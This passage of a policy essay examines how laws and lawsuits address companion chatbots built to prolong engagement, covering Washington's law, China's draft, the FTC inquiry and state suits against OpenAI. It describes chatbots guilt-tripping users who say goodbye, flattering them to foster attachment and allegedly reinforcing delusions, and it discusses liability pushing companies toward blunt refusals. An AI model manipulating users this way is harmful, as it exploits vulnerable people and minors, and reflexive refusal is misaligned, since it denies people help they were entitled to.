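Washington's law addresses the design more directly by requiring companies to take reasonable measures against techniques that prolong a minor's emotional relationship with a chatbot. Its examples include prompting users to return for companionship, excessive praise meant to foster attachment, and simulated loneliness or guilt when someone tries to leave. The last example closely matches the "emotional neglect" tactic in the Harvard audit of companion apps. The "one more thing" tactic, in which the chatbot hints at a secret, held people longest in the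 experiment, but it fits that example less well because it expresses no distress.

China's draft would have required chatbots to let users leave promptly when they asked to with a button or a keyword, whatever tone the chatbot took. A company can build that rule into its software without judging whether a particular sentence is manipulative, and an inspector can test it by timing the exit. The draft's ban on designing for dependence is much harder to enforce because an inspector would need evidence of the designers' intent.

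The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative techniques since February 2025, and Kran and colleagues cite it as a reason to test for dark patterns. But the ban applies only to techniques that materially distort someone's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, so it would be unlikely to cover a chatbot that keeps someone talking for an extra minute.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

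Company records could provide many of the answers that chatbot replies can't. On 11 September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to supply information about their companion chatbots. The first item on its public list was how the companies make money from user engagement. The agency also asked how they approve characters and test for harm before and after release.

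The Commission used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The orders require the companies to answer, but not to change anything. An earlier study of social media and video companies took almost four years, from the orders for data in December 2020 to the report in September 2024. On that timetable, a report on companions would appear in mid-2029. One of the seven companies, Character.AI, has already gone bankrupt.

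The answers would be most useful if they included launch decisions, since investors can already read most of what a list of revenue sources would tell them. The Commission may keep such details confidential, or publish them only without identifying the company they came from.

### The October 2026 suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix report that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages. Florida had filed a similar case in June, so nine state courts may rule on many of the same claims and could reach different results.

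The states mainly accuse OpenAI of deception, arguing that it called ChatGPT safe, trustworthy and reliable when the chatbot was giving dangerous medical advice, reinforcing delusions and failing to discourage suicide and violence. They cite promises about safety research that they say OpenAI broke, and the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+. They also accuse the company, partly under state privacy laws, of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa adds a count about OpenAI's tests of autonomous agents.

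The states suing OpenAI cite engagement to explain the alleged harm. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports their allegation that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion, and that this encouraged people to trust it and spend more time with it. Bernard and Hendrix write that the states treat the flattery and imitation of emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and build dependency.

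Like the other evidence about OpenAI's motives, that inference does not rule out the possibility that the company chose agreeable replies because users preferred them. The states can ask for the internal records that would help to show why it chose them.

In a consumer protection case, a state generally has to show that a company misled the public, and can often win without proving that the product caused a particular person's death. A state could therefore avoid the dispute over causation in the Raine family's lawsuit. Whether ChatGPT is a product or a service also matters less, because consumer protection laws usually cover both.

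A broken pledge could become evidence of deception. OpenAI told users in an August 2025 post that its goal wasn't to hold their attention. If records showed that staff had chosen a version of its chatbot because it held attention better, a state could argue that the statement was false. OpenAI's interest in return visits would be harder to challenge, because the company disclosed it in the same post. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to promise less or to word its promises more vaguely.

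*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) compares this approach to New Mexico's consumer protection case against Meta, which won a combined $942 million through a jury award and a later order by the judge. The states suing OpenAI want penalties, damages and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models, which has little to do with engagement.

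OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", such as parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. It also said it would work with states on policies "that apply to the entire AI industry". In its published statement, OpenAI answered the complaint about children better than the complaint about agreeable design, which also affects adults. Its argument for industry-wide policies has some merit, because if only ChatGPT had to become less agreeable, some of the people most attached to its manner might move to an app with weaker safeguards.

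### Free speech, vague rules and the return of refusals

Companies can argue that a chatbot's replies are speech and that the US Constitution limits a state's power to dictate them. Courts haven't settled this. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that platforms express themselves when they choose and arrange posts, but it left open whether this is also true of feeds that respond only to how users behave. A chatbot that picks replies by predicting whether the user will write back, as Chai's did, raises a similar question.

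This objection is stronger against some of the four kinds of duty than others. Courts tend to accept short factual notices, such as one saying that a companion chatbot isn't human. Rules that require a time limit or a working exit regulate the service more than its words. Washington's rule against excessive praise is the most vulnerable, because a court has to read what the chatbot wrote to apply it.

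It is also the hardest to define. A maths tutor that tells a struggling pupil "you worked really hard on that, let's do fractions tomorrow" praises the pupil and invites another visit. Washington's law should not apply to the tutor, because it targets companion chatbots and praise meant to create attachment or prolong use. But intent is hard to prove when nobody wrote the sentence and the model learned from ratings to produce it. The disagreement between DarkBench and its successor shows how much a verdict on friendliness can depend on the prompts and the judge.

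A rule about a narrower event, such as a user saying goodbye, is easier to apply. A regulator could repeat the Harvard researchers' goodbye test on each app and, if the rates differed widely, read the chatbots' replies to see why.

Critics also fear that liability will bring back blunt refusals. If one in every million supportive conversations about suicide led to a $5 million judgment, the expected cost would be $5 per conversation, more than ads in ChatGPT bring in from an average user in a year. A company that considered only that cost would send a crisis number and stop, even if a longer reply would have helped most users. California's reports could encourage the same response, because they count referrals, not whether anyone was better off afterwards.

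OpenAI has some reason not to do this, because the states allege that ChatGPT both assisted with violence and suicide and failed to discourage them. A bare "I can't help with that" might therefore not protect the company either. The incentive to refuse also depends on the kind of rule. Heavy damages for a bad answer make it financially risky to answer sensitive questions, whereas a ban on guilt-tripping users who say goodbye gives a company no reason to refuse questions on any subject.
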